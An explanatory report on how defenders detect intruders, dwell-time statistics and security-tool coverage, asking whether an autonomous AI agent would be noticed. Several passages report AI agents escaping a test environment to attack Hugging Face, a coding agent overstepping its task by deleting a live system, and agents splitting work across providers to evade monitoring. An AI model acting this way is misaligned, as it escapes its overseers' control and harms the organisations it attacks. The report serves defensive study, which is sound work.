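# Would defenders notice an autonomous AI agent inside their networks?

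## What counts as noticing an intruder?

Intrusion detection is the branch of computer security that deals with attackers who have already got into a network. It is needed because passwords, firewalls and software updates keep out most attackers but not all. For decades, the attackers who got in were people using tools they controlled. Since 2025, some attackers have handed much of the work to AI agents. An agent working alone was still a hypothetical threat until July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had driven a break-in at the company "end to end". Whether defenders would notice such an agent depends a good deal on what counts as noticing.

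### From a record to a response

At a hypothetical freight company, a backup program logs in to the customer database every night under its own account and copies the contents. At ten past three one Sunday morning, the same account logs in from a laptop in the sales office. An intruder took over that laptop on Friday, found the backup account's password, and is now spreading to other machines, which security professionals call lateral movement.

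For the company to catch this, five things have to happen in order: a computer records the login, the record sets off an alert, someone investigates the alert, that person recognises an intrusion, and the company responds before the intruder has finished. *Introducing the Funnel of Fidelity* (2019), by SpecterOps, a security firm that helps companies build detection programmes, describes nearly the same chain as collection, detection, triage, investigation and remediation. Each stage filters out most of what reaches it, so millions of recorded events become hundreds of alerts, and then perhaps a dozen leads that deserve a proper look. If any stage fails, the later stages have nothing to work on.

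Telemetry is the records that computers, networks and cloud services keep of their activity. On individual machines, much of it comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. In a memorandum to US federal agencies, the White House (2021) described EDR as continuous monitoring and collection of data from workstations, phones and servers, combined with automated, rule-based analysis and response. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* lists recently run commands, network connections, launched programs and new scheduled tasks as data that EDR can supply. Suppose the freight company has EDR on its laptops but keeps the database in a cloud service that produces no logs, a possibility the same guidance warns of. The login then leaves no record in the database service. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls working without logs "flying blind",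 although SpecterOps thinks security teams blame missing telemetry too readily. Most of the organisations it dealt with collected enough to make a start, and few made full use of it.

**The alert.** Now suppose the database does keep a log and sends it to the company's security information and event management system (SIEM). A SIEM gathers telemetry from many sources and raises an alert when activity matches a fixed rule or departs from a baseline of normal activity. Here it raises no alert, because nobody wrote a rule tying the backup account to the backup server, and a login by that account at three in the morning is normal. The SIEM stores the record, but nobody reads it.

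SpecterOps often met this failure after red-team exercises, in which an organisation hires attackers (the red team) to test its defenders (the blue team). After being told how the attack went, a defender would search the SIEM, find the event and announce that the team had seen it, when the team had only stored it. Coverage can also be patchy. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers, the machines that manage accounts and permissions, and so has a blind spot on the other two. Honeypots avoid most of the trouble with baselines. A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so any use of it is suspicious, whatever the hour or account.

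**The investigation.** Suppose instead that a rule exists and triggers an alert. The alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors alerts. *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a SOC the job of limiting the damage from attacks that get past preventive controls. Its first task is triage, deciding which alerts to investigate and which to dismiss. The freight company's night analyst has two hundred alerts in the queue, knows that backup jobs malfunction, and closes this one as a false positive, an alert raised by harmless activity.

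SpecterOps describes organisations that had a detection rule for the technique its red team used. The alert fired, but the analyst dismissed it because they did not know the technique well enough to tell it from ordinary traffic. The Australian Signals Directorate says that a flood of false positives causes "alert fatigue", and considers collecting too much data a more common mistake than collecting too little. More automation has not yet removed the difficulty. According to *BlueSTAR* (2026), a proposal for autonomous cyber defence, security teams have automated detection and scripted their routine responses, but human analysts still judge which alerts are real.

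A more careful analyst might investigate the login and still not recognise the intrusion. She might guess that a colleague ran the backup by hand, change the password as a precaution and return to the queue, leaving the intruder on the sales laptop. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes the ideas she has confused. An event is anything observable that happens on a computing system. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. An incident endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or is about to, or it violates or threatens to violate the law or security rules. Somebody has to decide that adverse events amount to an incident.

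The analyst lacked correlation, the joining of separate weak signals into one picture of an attack. On Friday an unfamiliar program started on the laptop. On Saturday the laptop tried to reach forty machines it had never contacted, and then the login occurred. Each event has an innocent explanation, but it is hard to think of one that covers all three. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, argues that an agent-led intrusion can be recognised by how behaviour lines up across time, systems and organisations. If that is right, a defender who looks at alerts one at a time will do badly against agents even with excellent telemetry.

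An analyst may notice an intrusion too late to prevent harm, for example by recognizing it at nine on Monday morning when the customer records were stolen at four on Sunday. SpecterOps counts an attack as detected only if it led to some remedial action. That standard is sensible for a security department but a little too strict for measuring how often anyone notices. Nelson and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident may be more obvious later in an attack, when the damage may also be much larger. Software can shorten the delay by locking an account as soon as a detection rule is triggered, but the Australian Signals Directorate cautions that a badly configured system of this kind will also lock out legitimate users.

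If each of the five links held nine times in ten, given that the links before it had held, the whole chain would hold for 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of suspicious actions. But an intruder rarely takes just one action. Even if the chain held for only one action in ten, defenders would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of catching at least one of twenty actions, provided the chances were independent. Usually they aren't, because one failure can affect many actions. A database without logs records none of the actions taken on it, and an analyst who has decided that the backup account is harmless will probably decide the same next time.

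### Noticed at all, noticed in time, recognised as an AI

The company that discovers the intrusion on Monday has noticed it, but not in time to stop the intruder from reaching its goal, and nobody there has yet asked whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. Whether defenders notice an intrusion, whether they notice it in time, and whether they recognize an AI agent are separate questions, and a figure for one can badly mislead readers about the others.

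Dwell time, the usual measure of delay, is the time from an intruder's first entry until anyone discovers the intrusion. Here it is about three days. That would be a good result against an intruder who needs a month to find anything worth stealing, but useless against one who needs an afternoon. So a fall in dwell time is an improvement only if attackers have not sped up by more.

Defenders can notice an intrusion without recognising that the intruder is an AI, because alerts respond to actions. A rule that flags the use of a backup account on the wrong machine works whether a person or a language model is using the account. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an analysis of the Hugging Face case, finds that the operator's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not. Defences built for human attackers therefore already give some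 protection against AI agents.

How much protection this gives is disputed. In a study of how to detect AI attackers, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect agents to vary their behaviour enough to weaken both fixed rules and baselines, and to blend in with the AI agents that companies use for routine administration. This is a forecast, not a measurement. The freight company's staff could easily recognise the activity on the laptop as an AI agent's, but assume the agent was one of their own and so miss the intrusion.

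Recognising that an intruder is an AI matters more for what the defenders do next. Mittelsteadt and colleagues list six questions they want detection to answer, and the first is "What activity is agentic, and what activity is human-directed?" It comes before whether the behaviour is malicious and whether it belongs to a wider campaign. A team that knows it faces an agent has reason to expect the next move within seconds, to suspect that other organisations are under attack at the same time, and to contact the company that supplies the model.

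### How much of the attack the AI runs

In this report, an autonomous agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) borrows the scheme used for self-driving cars to define six levels of autonomy, from Level 0, where a person works without tools, to Level 5, where an AI handles every task without human intervention. At Level 2, a model helps with the planning and a person carries out the plan. In mid-2025, the paper described Level 5 as an aspiration.

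Real attacks soon became more autonomous. In a spying campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025, its model did 80–90% of the work against about thirty targets, and *BlueSTAR* puts human involvement at four to six decision points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, reported no known real attack that an AI had run from beginning to end. By April, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute had found two models that could complete a simulated 32-step intrusion without human help, though on a small and weakly defended network. In July, an AI ran a real attack from beginning to end.

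*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the model is able to do. The same model can be set up to need a person's approval at every step or to act without it, so an agent's degree of autonomy is limited evidence of its skill. A defender may be unable to tell from a single login which setup is in use. If the difference shows at all, it will be over a longer period, as pauses in activity while the person who must approve each step sleeps.

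### Who is in a position to notice

Some agents break in because a hostile operator sent them. Others have strayed from the task their owners gave them. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) divides these into agents that escape the environment where they were running and agents that stay there but go beyond what their owners intended. Its example of the second kind is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division. In December 2025, the agent was supposed to fix a routine bug but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The Hugging Face intruder was an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and attacked without human direction, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026).

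An escaped agent and a hostile operator's agent may look alike to the victim, but an escaped agent's owner could also raise the alarm. The owner has good reason to stop the agent and probably holds a record of what it did, whereas a criminal who watches an agent break into a company will not report it. An agent that oversteps inside its own company's network is in one respect harder for the SOC to notice, because its account and access are genuine.

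Besides the victim, the agent's host might notice it. The host is the organisation whose computers the agent runs on, which may be a laboratory testing a model, a business using one, or a cloud company renting servers to a customer it knows little about. The model provider might also notice, because it can see the requests sent to its model. Anthropic, the provider in the 2025 spying campaign, noticed the campaign this way and could see activity across all the targets, which no single victim could. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink. Attackers can divide a job among several companies' models, so that each provider sees only a harmless-looking fragment, and an attacker who runs a freely downloadable model on private machines has no provider watching.

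The remaining party that might notice is an outsider, such as the police, a security researcher or another victim. The usual term is internal detection when the victim finds the first evidence itself, and external notification when it first learns of the intrusion from someone else, whether a model provider or an outsider. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to take external reports seriously, including complaints that one of their own machines is attacking the caller's. The owner of an escaped agent could well learn of the escape from such a complaint.

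## How long do intruders stay before anyone notices?

The freight company found its intruder quickly by the standards of real investigations. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm, gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions the firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. About 42% of the intrusions were detected within a week and another 20% within a month, but 27% went undetected for one to six months and nearly 12% for longer.

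Long intrusions tend to involve intruders who want to stay. The median stay was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false or stolen identities and send their earnings to the regime. Several of these workers lasted more than a year. Unlike most intruders, they use accounts their employer gave them, so their logins look genuine for the same reason that those of a company's own AI agent do.

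One suspected Chinese espionage group stayed much longer, for a mean of 393 days, in cases where it used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a program through which an intruder sends commands to a machine). A few very long cases can raise a mean, so this figure is not directly comparable with the medians of 14 and 122 days. BRICKSTORM turned up in only about 1.2% of the year's investigations.

Discovery has become much faster. Mandiant's median time to discovery was 416 days in 2011, 146 in 2015, 56 in 2019 and 10 in 2023, before two small rises brought it to 14. The report attributes the latest rise to more cases in which the intruder wanted long-term access, and espionage groups did rise from 8% to 16% of the attackers the firm encountered in a year. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a post announcing the figures, instead attributes it to attackers getting better at evading defences.

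An ordinary company has more to fear if attackers in general have become harder to catch than if Mandiant investigated more espionage cases. The change in the mix of cases looks like the better explanation. If every kind of attacker had become stealthier, victims who found their own intruders should have taken longer to do so, but their median fell from 10 days to 9. A change of three days is also small compared with the swings within regions. In the same year, the median rose from 6 days to 15 in Japan and the Asia-Pacific, and fell by a week, to 20 days, in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

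### Who finds the intruder

The victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of the 2025 investigations. An outside party, such as the police or a security company, told the victim in 34% of cases, and the attacker did so in the remaining 14%, usually in a ransom note. Mandiant also reports ransomware cases separately, and their figures are quite different.

| How the victim found out | Share of all cases | Median dwell time | Share of ransomware cases | Median dwell time |
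|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found it internally | 52% | 9 days | 41% | 12 days |
| Told by an outside party | 34% | 25 days | 15% | 8 days |
| Told by the attacker | 14% | 7 days | 44% | 5 days |

Across all cases, victims who found the intruder themselves did so after a median of 9 days, while those who heard from an outsider did so after a median of 25. A victim's own staff find the easier intrusions early and outsiders come across the ones they miss later, so the longer median does not mean that outsiders are slow. The outsiders' median rose from 11 days to 25 in a year, which accounts for much of the rise in the overall figure and is what one would expect from a year with more espionage.

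The internal share rose from 43% in 2024, but it has moved between 37% and 62% since 2015 without a steady trend. Kutscher takes the latest rise as a sign that organisations can see more of what happens on their networks, but it may only be another fluctuation. Since 2015, the median time to internal discovery has fallen from 56 days to 9. Companies now find intruders much sooner when they find them at all, but there is little sign that they find a larger proportion of them.

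In the ransomware cases, internal discovery was the slowest of the three routes. Victims learned of the intrusion from the attacker after five days, but took twelve to find the intruder themselves. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for restoring them, and that demand ends the dwell time. Defenders can therefore find an intruder on the twelfth day only if the attacker has not yet made the demand. The five-day figure measures how long the criminals took to finish, and we can infer from it only that the defenders had not noticed them by then.

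Staff alertness can matter as much as tools. In one of Mandiant's cases, an employee downloaded a tampered copy of a popular program, and the group behind it passed its access to a ransomware gang, which spread through the network, stole a large volume of customer data and encrypted the company's systems. While the company was still recovering, someone there downloaded another tampered program, and a different gang got in the same way. This time the security team removed the intruders within two hours. Mandiant credits the vigilance left over from the first attack, but adds that the team had again missed the download and reacted to what the gang did on the network. This is only one company, but two similar attacks close together ended very differently.

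### Why other datasets give other numbers

*Nowhere, man* (2026), by the security company Sophos, reports a median of three days. It covers 661 cases that Sophos handled between November 2024 and October 2025, nearly the same period as Mandiant's data. The two medians differ mainly because the victims do. In the Sophos data, 84% of the cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and more than half of the victims had 250 or fewer. More importantly, 69% of the cases came from customers who already paid Sophos to monitor their networks. The median for those customers was two days. For organisations that called Sophos in to investigate an incident, it was five days, or six excluding ransomware cases.

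Changing which cases go into the dataset can therefore make defenders look faster or slower, even if they detect intruders no sooner or later than before. SecurityBrief UK reported in 2025 that an earlier Sophos median had dropped from four days to two because the company had started to include its monitored customers.

Sophos thinks defenders have become faster, but it attributes short dwell times partly to attackers, who now move about as fast as they can. In its cases, data theft typically occurred a little over three days after the attack began, and discovery came less than two hours after the theft. That is much better than learning of a theft months later, but still too late to prevent it.

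Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on a wider range of sources, with cases from police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers as well as its own investigators. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary by Thailand's computer emergency team, counts more than 31,000 incidents and 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. The report is most useful here for checking how typical Mandiant's clients are, and they appear far from typical on ransomware. It featured in 13% of Mandiant's investigations, compared with 48% of Verizon's breaches according to OffSeq's *Verizon DBIR 2026*, another summary.

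Outside ransomware, Mandiant's clients learned of the intrusion from the attacker in 10% of cases, compared with 44% in ransomware cases. If ransomware made up 48% of the caseload and nothing else changed, the attacker would tell the victim in about 26% of cases (0.48 × 44% + 0.52 × 10%) instead of 14%. The share of intrusions detected internally would fall from 52% to about 47%. These are rough estimates, since the two firms may define ransomware cases differently, but they suggest that among breaches in general, more victims may find out because the attacker wants them to.

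### The intrusions that nobody has found

All of these datasets include only intrusions that somebody discovered, so they leave out those that are still undetected and have no dwell time yet. Statisticians call such data censored, and they usually count each unfinished case as lasting at least until now. That isn't possible here because nobody knows how many unfinished cases there are.

Suppose that for every 100 intrusions with Mandiant's spread of dwell times there are another 25 that nobody ever finds. Line up all 125 from the quickest discovery to the slowest, with the undiscovered ones at the far end. The middle one is now the 63rd. Since about 62 of Mandiant's 100 came to light within 30 days, the 63rd took a little over a month. The true median would be more than twice the published one, although only a fifth of intrusions went undiscovered. Larger numbers of undiscovered cases move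 it further:

| Undiscovered intrusions per 100 discovered | Share of all intrusions | True median time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14 days |
| 25 | 20% | a little over a month |
| 50 | 33% | between one and six months |
| 80 | 44% | between six months and a year |
| more than 100 | over 50% | no median, because most are never found |

The same correction applies to the 52% figure, which is the share of discovered intrusions that the victim found first, not the chance that a company will notice an intruder. If there were 50 undiscovered intrusions for every 100 discovered, victims would have found 52 out of 150, or about 35%.

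Mandiant also misses many of the quickest discoveries, because a company whose own staff catch an intruder within the hour has little reason to hire outside investigators. Leaving these out pushes the median up. If there were 50 of them for every 100 Mandiant cases, and no undiscovered intrusions, the median of all 150 would be a week or less. Adding 50 undiscovered intrusions would bring it back to 14 days. The published figure could therefore be right by chance or badly wrong in either direction, and more cases of the same kind would not be enough to tell which.

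Some undiscovered intrusions may have been short. Mandiant counts the days an attacker is present before detection, which works for intruders who are still inside when defenders find them. But an intruder who copies a database in three hours and leaves for good may go undiscovered for years, or forever, and leaves much less for defenders to find by chance later. A count of undiscovered intrusions would have to include these short visits as well as the spies who are still inside.

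### Where an intruder can last a year

In the very long cases, the intruders went unnoticed because they worked on machines that nobody was watching. EDR software generally does not run on edge devices, the firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways that sit between a company's network and the internet. Manufacturers give these devices minimal operating systems so that nearly all their computing power goes into handling traffic, which leaves little room for security software or stored logs. Companies also restart them rarely, update them late and often leave them off the inventory of machines to maintain. The BRICKSTORM intruders stayed on devices of this kind.

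Hypervisors have a similar weakness. A hypervisor is the software that lets one physical computer run many virtual ones, and a large company may keep most of its servers on a few of them. Many hypervisors have their own specialised operating systems, which standard EDR software does not support. An intruder who controls the hypervisor can reach the virtual servers' data without logging in to them, so the EDR on those servers may record nothing even if it is working properly.

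These intrusions defeat the first link in the chain from record to response, for reasons that are only partly technical. Virtualisation platforms do keep logs of logins, copied machines and changed permissions, but Mandiant finds that companies often fail to send them to the SIEM. Many companies also watch the traffic that crosses their outer boundary far more closely than the traffic between their own machines, where lateral movement would show. At one client, all the traffic from a compromised part of the network to the cloud appeared to come from a single address, so investigators could not tell which of it came from the machines they already knew the intruder had used. The BRICKSTORM group also collected valid passwords, so the activity defenders could see resembled an administrator's.

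Smaller companies with less patient intruders also have blind spots. Sophos found unprotected systems in 29% of its cases. Missing logs were also among its most common findings, and the number of cases with expired logs doubled in a year. This was largely due to firewalls, some of which kept logs for seven days by default and others for only 24 hours.

Log retention matters most once a company discovers a long intrusion. BRICKSTORM intrusions went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. If a company keeps its logs for 90 days, as Mandiant says many do to save money, its oldest surviving entry in an average case dates from about day 303. Without logs from the first ten months, the company probably cannot find out how the intruder got in, so it cannot be confident that it has closed off that route. Some organisations keep logs for 360 days, which would still miss the first month. EDR systems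 often keep their alerts for 180 days or more, but usually keep the detailed telemetry behind them for only 7 to 30 days. Mandiant recommends keeping records of administrators' actions for at least a year, a minimum that is still shorter than the average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

Expired logs can also make dwell times look shorter than they were. Investigators date the start of an intrusion from the earliest evidence of it. If a company deletes its logs after 90 days and the only traces were in those logs, an intruder who arrived 300 days ago may seem to have arrived 90 days ago. Other evidence, such as the date on a file, may reveal the earlier arrival, but some espionage groups alter or delete that too. The longest dwell times are therefore best read as minimums.

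Mandiant recommends extending logging to the neglected devices, because better alerts would not help much on a machine that produces no telemetry. It also advises companies to search their stored records regularly for unusual activity, without waiting for an alert. Both measures cost money, and the searches can go back only as far as the logs do.

### Human baselines and AI agents

Nearly all of this evidence concerns human intruders. Mandiant holds that the vast majority of breaches in 2025 still came from human and systemic failures, and does not consider 2025 the year breaches became "the direct result of AI". Attackers did use AI to research their targets, deceive employees and write malware. In one case, a password-stealing program checked whether the victim's machine had AI tools installed and, if so, gave them a prepared instruction to search for configuration files. The AI did only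 this small task within otherwise ordinary malware and did not direct the attack.

Sophos also saw no sign that the autonomous AI attacker had arrived in 2025. Its responders could verify only one case of an attacker using generative AI, a faked video that the target reported before it did any harm. Verizon's figures have the same limitation. According to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches*, Verizon gathered its data before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that shook the security industry.

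These judgements are less firm than they sound, because an intrusion can involve both "human and systemic failures" and AI. If an agent breaks in through a server that nobody updated, an investigator can correctly blame the missing update without asking whether a person or an AI exploited it. Sophos itself says that it is nearly impossible to prove that AI wrote a particular phishing email. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected also took place in 2025, so datasets like these may include a few unlabelled intrusions run largely by AI, though probably too few to affect the medians much.

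These figures are a baseline for human intruders, and the parts that depend on the intruder's pace and motives may not apply to agents. The shortest dwell-time band that Mandiant publishes is "one week or less", which includes both a discovery after twenty minutes and one after six days. An agent that works at machine speed might still be in the network after twenty minutes but long gone after six days. The 14% of victims who heard from the attacker are also a poor guide, because an agent that has escaped from a test, as the Hugging Face intruder had, has no obvious reason to send a ransom note, and its victim would have to find out some other way.

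The blind spots are more likely to carry over to AI agents, since they depend on the defender's equipment. A router without EDR records no more of an agent's commands than of a person's, and a log that expires after 24 hours can't help an investigation that starts later, whoever the intruder was. It is uncertain whether agents will seek out these blind spots as experienced spies do. An agent that stays on ordinary laptops and servers is working where defenders have installed most of their sensors.

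## How much of a simulated attack do security tools flag?

Sensors on ordinary laptops and servers help only if they flag what an intruder does there. Real breaches are a poor guide to how often they do, because investigators rarely know everything the intruder did. In a simulated attack, the tester has a complete list of the actions and can check whether the tools flagged each one.

### Attacks on live defences

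In breach-and-attack simulation, a company runs harmless versions of attackers' actions against its working defences. The freight company might have a test laptop log in to the customer database with the backup account, then send a file of invented customer records to an outside address. The company then checks whether its defences blocked each action, whether the SIEM received a record of it, and whether anything raised an alert. People usually write the scripts that perform these actions. Help Net Security's *What breach and attack simulation needs to become in the AI era* (2026), a sponsored article by an engineer at the simulation company Picus Security, describes red teams reading reports of new attacks, picking out the techniques and turning them into scripts.

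Picus pools its customers' results in an annual Blue Report. The 2026 edition covers more than 338 million simulated attacks on live systems between January and June. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports that defences blocked 69% of them, logged 58% and raised an alert for 14%. A year earlier, the rates were 62%, 54% and 14% across more than 160 million simulations (Picus Security, 2025).

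An action that a firewall blocks without raising an alert matters much less than one that succeeds without an alert, and the averages do not separate the two. They do set limits, provided all three cover the same actions. Of every 100 actions, 31 got past the defences and 14 raised an alert. If all 14 alerts were for actions that got past the defences, 17 actions succeeded without an alert; if none were, all 31 did. So between 17% and 31% of the simulated actions succeeded without an alert.

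Defences do worse against an intruder who already has a working login, as in the freight company's case. The figures below come from Underhill and from Mitchell (2026), in *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence*.

| Simulated action | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| All actions | 69% |
| All actions after the attacker has logged in | 37% |
| One conspicuous form of lateral movement | about 90% |
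| Looking around the network and collecting data | about 10% |
| Sending stolen data out | 7% |

Defences are good at stopping actions that hardly any legitimate users perform. Many people look through shared folders as part of their jobs, so blocking this would also stop staff from working. A low blocking rate for such actions is partly deliberate, but it leaves alerts as the main protection against them.

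Picus sells these simulations and gains if companies believe they have gaps that only a simulation will find. The sponsored article overstates the figures while arguing for a newer kind of simulation. It says that one attack in seven produces an alert and the other six "stay invisible", but by Picus's own figures, about four in seven leave a log, and defences block most of the seven.

The rates could be too low or too high. Picus writes the simulations, and including more quiet techniques would lower the scores. Companies that pay to attack themselves are probably more careful than most, which would raise the scores. The enormous sample doesn't rule out either problem, because one customer can run the same action thousands of times. Mitchell reports that in one year the blocking rate fell by 30 points to 40% in education and rose by 29 points to 79% in transportation. Such large changes are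 more likely to come from different customers or different tests than from a change in a whole industry's security. The exact rates therefore deserve little trust, though the wide gap between logging and alerting appears in both years.

### Why a logged action often raises no alert

If every alert starts from a log, then of every 100 simulated actions, 42 left no log, 44 left a log that no rule turned into an alert, and 14 raised an alert.

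Some logged actions have to go without an alert, since a SOC could not handle an alert for every one. But many rules that should fire do not. Picus attributes 49% of rule failures to performance problems, up from 24% a year earlier, and 41% to problems with collecting logs. Underhill takes this to mean that companies now have more trouble processing telemetry efficiently than gathering it. Kaspersky, a security company that sells advice to SOCs, also finds that most of them collect far more data than they use. According to ITWeb's *Addressing the 57% blind spot* (2026), large portions of that data never enter real-time detection.

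A broken rule can be hard to spot. Suppose the freight company does write a rule to detect use of the backup account on the wrong machine, and a software update later changes the format of the database's log. The rule still runs every few minutes and appears to work, but it finds nothing. Failures like this were common in a study by the security company Conifers of 14,652 detection rules among its customers, described in Markovic (2026), *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*. Some rules had conditions that could never be true, and others searched a table that did not contain the relevant events, yet the company's dashboard still showed them all as deployed. In the average organisation, 47% of rules needed attention, but that figure is not the share that would miss an attack, because it includes duplicates and rules that fire so often that analysts ignore them.

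Companies also cannot fix all of their detection rules, because some come from the makers of EDR and cloud security tools, and customers usually cannot inspect or change those. If one of these rules produces too many false positives, the SOC can switch it off and risk missing real attacks, or leave it on and keep receiving the false alerts.

ITWeb reports that most organisations judge their SOCs by the average time they take to detect and respond to threats. Like dwell times, these averages leave out threats that nobody detects.

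### How many techniques the rules cover

Another way to find gaps is to read the detection rules without running an attack. Reviewers usually compare the rules with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques used by real attackers, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains. CardinalOps, which sells software for managing detection rules, makes this comparison every year for its customers' SIEMs. Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* reports that in the 2025 comparison, the average company had rules for 21% of the techniques, and for only four of the ten that attackers use most. On average, 13% of the rules could never fire, for reasons such as a missing field in a log.

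The study covered more than 13,000 distinct rules in hundreds of working SIEMs. BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025) adds that these companies already collected enough telemetry to detect over 90% of the techniques. This is the same gap between logging and alerting, found by a different method. The gap is not closing quickly. Coverage in 2025 was two points higher than in 2024 but below the 24% that eSecurity Planet's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 76 Percent of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* reported from an earlier edition of the study.

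CardinalOps looked only at SIEM rules, so other tools may detect some of the remaining 79% of techniques. In the Conifers study, SIEM rules were a minority of companies' detection rules. The catalogue also includes techniques that cannot work against a particular company, such as attacks on a cloud service it does not use. When Conifers counted all of a company's tools and only the techniques relevant to it, average coverage was 64%.

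Even that figure may be too high, because coverage counts the rules that exist, whether or not they catch the attack. An attacker can carry out one technique in several ways, and a rule may catch only one of them. Security Magazine noted in its account of CardinalOps's first study that real coverage was lower than the published figure for this reason. Both companies also have a commercial reason to find gaps. CardinalOps sells a remedy, and Conifers recommends AI that writes detection rules automatically.

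### Why laboratory scores are so much higher

MITRE also tests security products directly in its ATT&CK Evaluations. Its staff use the methods of a known hacking group to attack a laboratory network protected by a vendor's product. In the latest round with published results, MITRE (2025) imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal gang, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. Eleven vendors took part. In the detection test, the attack continues whatever the product does, so that every step can set off an alert. A separate test measures how well products block attacks.

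Sophos reports that its product detected all 90 small steps in the detection test, though according to a footnote this was in the "Configuration Change" run. ESET, another participant, explains that vendors could adjust their products after the first run and then face the attack again. Trend Micro also says it achieved its 100% result after a configuration change. Cybereason reports detecting all 90 steps without any changes.

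ESET scored only 66.67% for detection, but 100% for protection. The company, which has an interest in defending its score, argues that labelling every minor step just gives analysts more to read. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, an outside analysis, found that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful of alerts for each scenario, whereas Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds. The products with few alerts did not necessarily detect less, because they combined related alerts into single cases. This automatic correlation would have helped the freight company's analyst.

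MITRE also tested for false positives using only harmless activity. According to Forrester, products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked some of it. Cybereason still advertises "zero false positives", which could be accurate if it is counting only the detection test. The other eight vendors were not named as blocking anything, which looks good, but a short laboratory test contains far less harmless activity than a company produces in a day.

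MITRE dropped one test, in which an attacker tampered with the system that verifies users' identities. The evaluators had trouble telling the attack from legitimate administration, even though they had planned it. An analyst in a security operations center would know much less about the attack.

The laboratory makes detection easier in several ways:

- **The attack is familiar.** Thompson and McIntyre, in *Game of clones*, Sophos's account of the test, found that much of the espionage scenario seemed to follow a published report on the group's malware. The report's publisher was Trend Micro, which was also taking the test.
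- **The sensors are in place.** When the simulated criminals created a new server in the victim's cloud account, the laboratory automatically installed Sophos's EDR on it. MITRE did include some devices without security software, and Forrester says these were a blind spot for many vendors.
- **Experts run the product.** A vendor's own specialists set it up and know that an attack is coming. At an ordinary company, the same product may depend on a rule that broke months ago.

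According to TechSpective (2025), the evaluations have at times encouraged "teaching to the test", although the 2025 round was more realistic. The results may also be inflated because vendors that expect to do badly have a reason to stay away. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that participation fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the last round. MITRE's chief technology officer conceded that MITRE might have made the test too hard.

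The laboratory scores therefore show the most that good products can detect when everything is working. The studies of broken rules suggest that poor configuration accounts for a good part of the gap between those scores and Picus's 14%. The gap is not an exact measure of that effect, though, because the two tests use different attacks and count different things.

### From single steps to a whole intrusion

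An alert rate of 14% per action does not mean that defenders notice 14% of intrusions, because an intruder takes many actions and an analyst may dismiss an alert.

Averages also hide differences between companies. If one company in seven raised an alert for every action and the other six raised none, the average would still be about 14%. An intruder would then set off an alert immediately at the first company and never at the others. Real differences are surely less extreme, but combining the average rate over many steps, as if every company had it, would still overstate the chance of detection.

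Picus's figures suggest that defences often miss an intruder who is looking around but react when the intruder does something conspicuous. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the intruder wants. Someone who needs control of the whole network will probably have to do something conspicuous to get it, but the freight company's intruder needed only one database and already had its password.

Scripted simulations also don't capture an agent's ability to try another way when it is blocked. If a defence blocks a script, the tester records a success for the defender and moves on to the next script. Suppose there are three ways to carry out a step and defences block each of them 69% of the time. A script that tries one way gets through 31% of the time. An agent that tries all three gets through 1 − 0.69³, or about 67% of the time, if the outcomes are independent. They often won't be, because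 one well-placed control may stop all three. Even so, blocking rates from scripted tests probably overstate how well defences would hold against a persistent attacker.

Persistence also creates more chances for an alert. Each failed attempt is another action that might set off a rule, and a run of failures by one account is suspicious even when no single failure is. An agent that tries another approach after a failure might therefore be more likely than a script both to reach its goal and to leave signs of the attempt. We can't tell from these tests how the two effects balance, because Picus's results come from prepared simulations and MITRE's from imitations of human groups.

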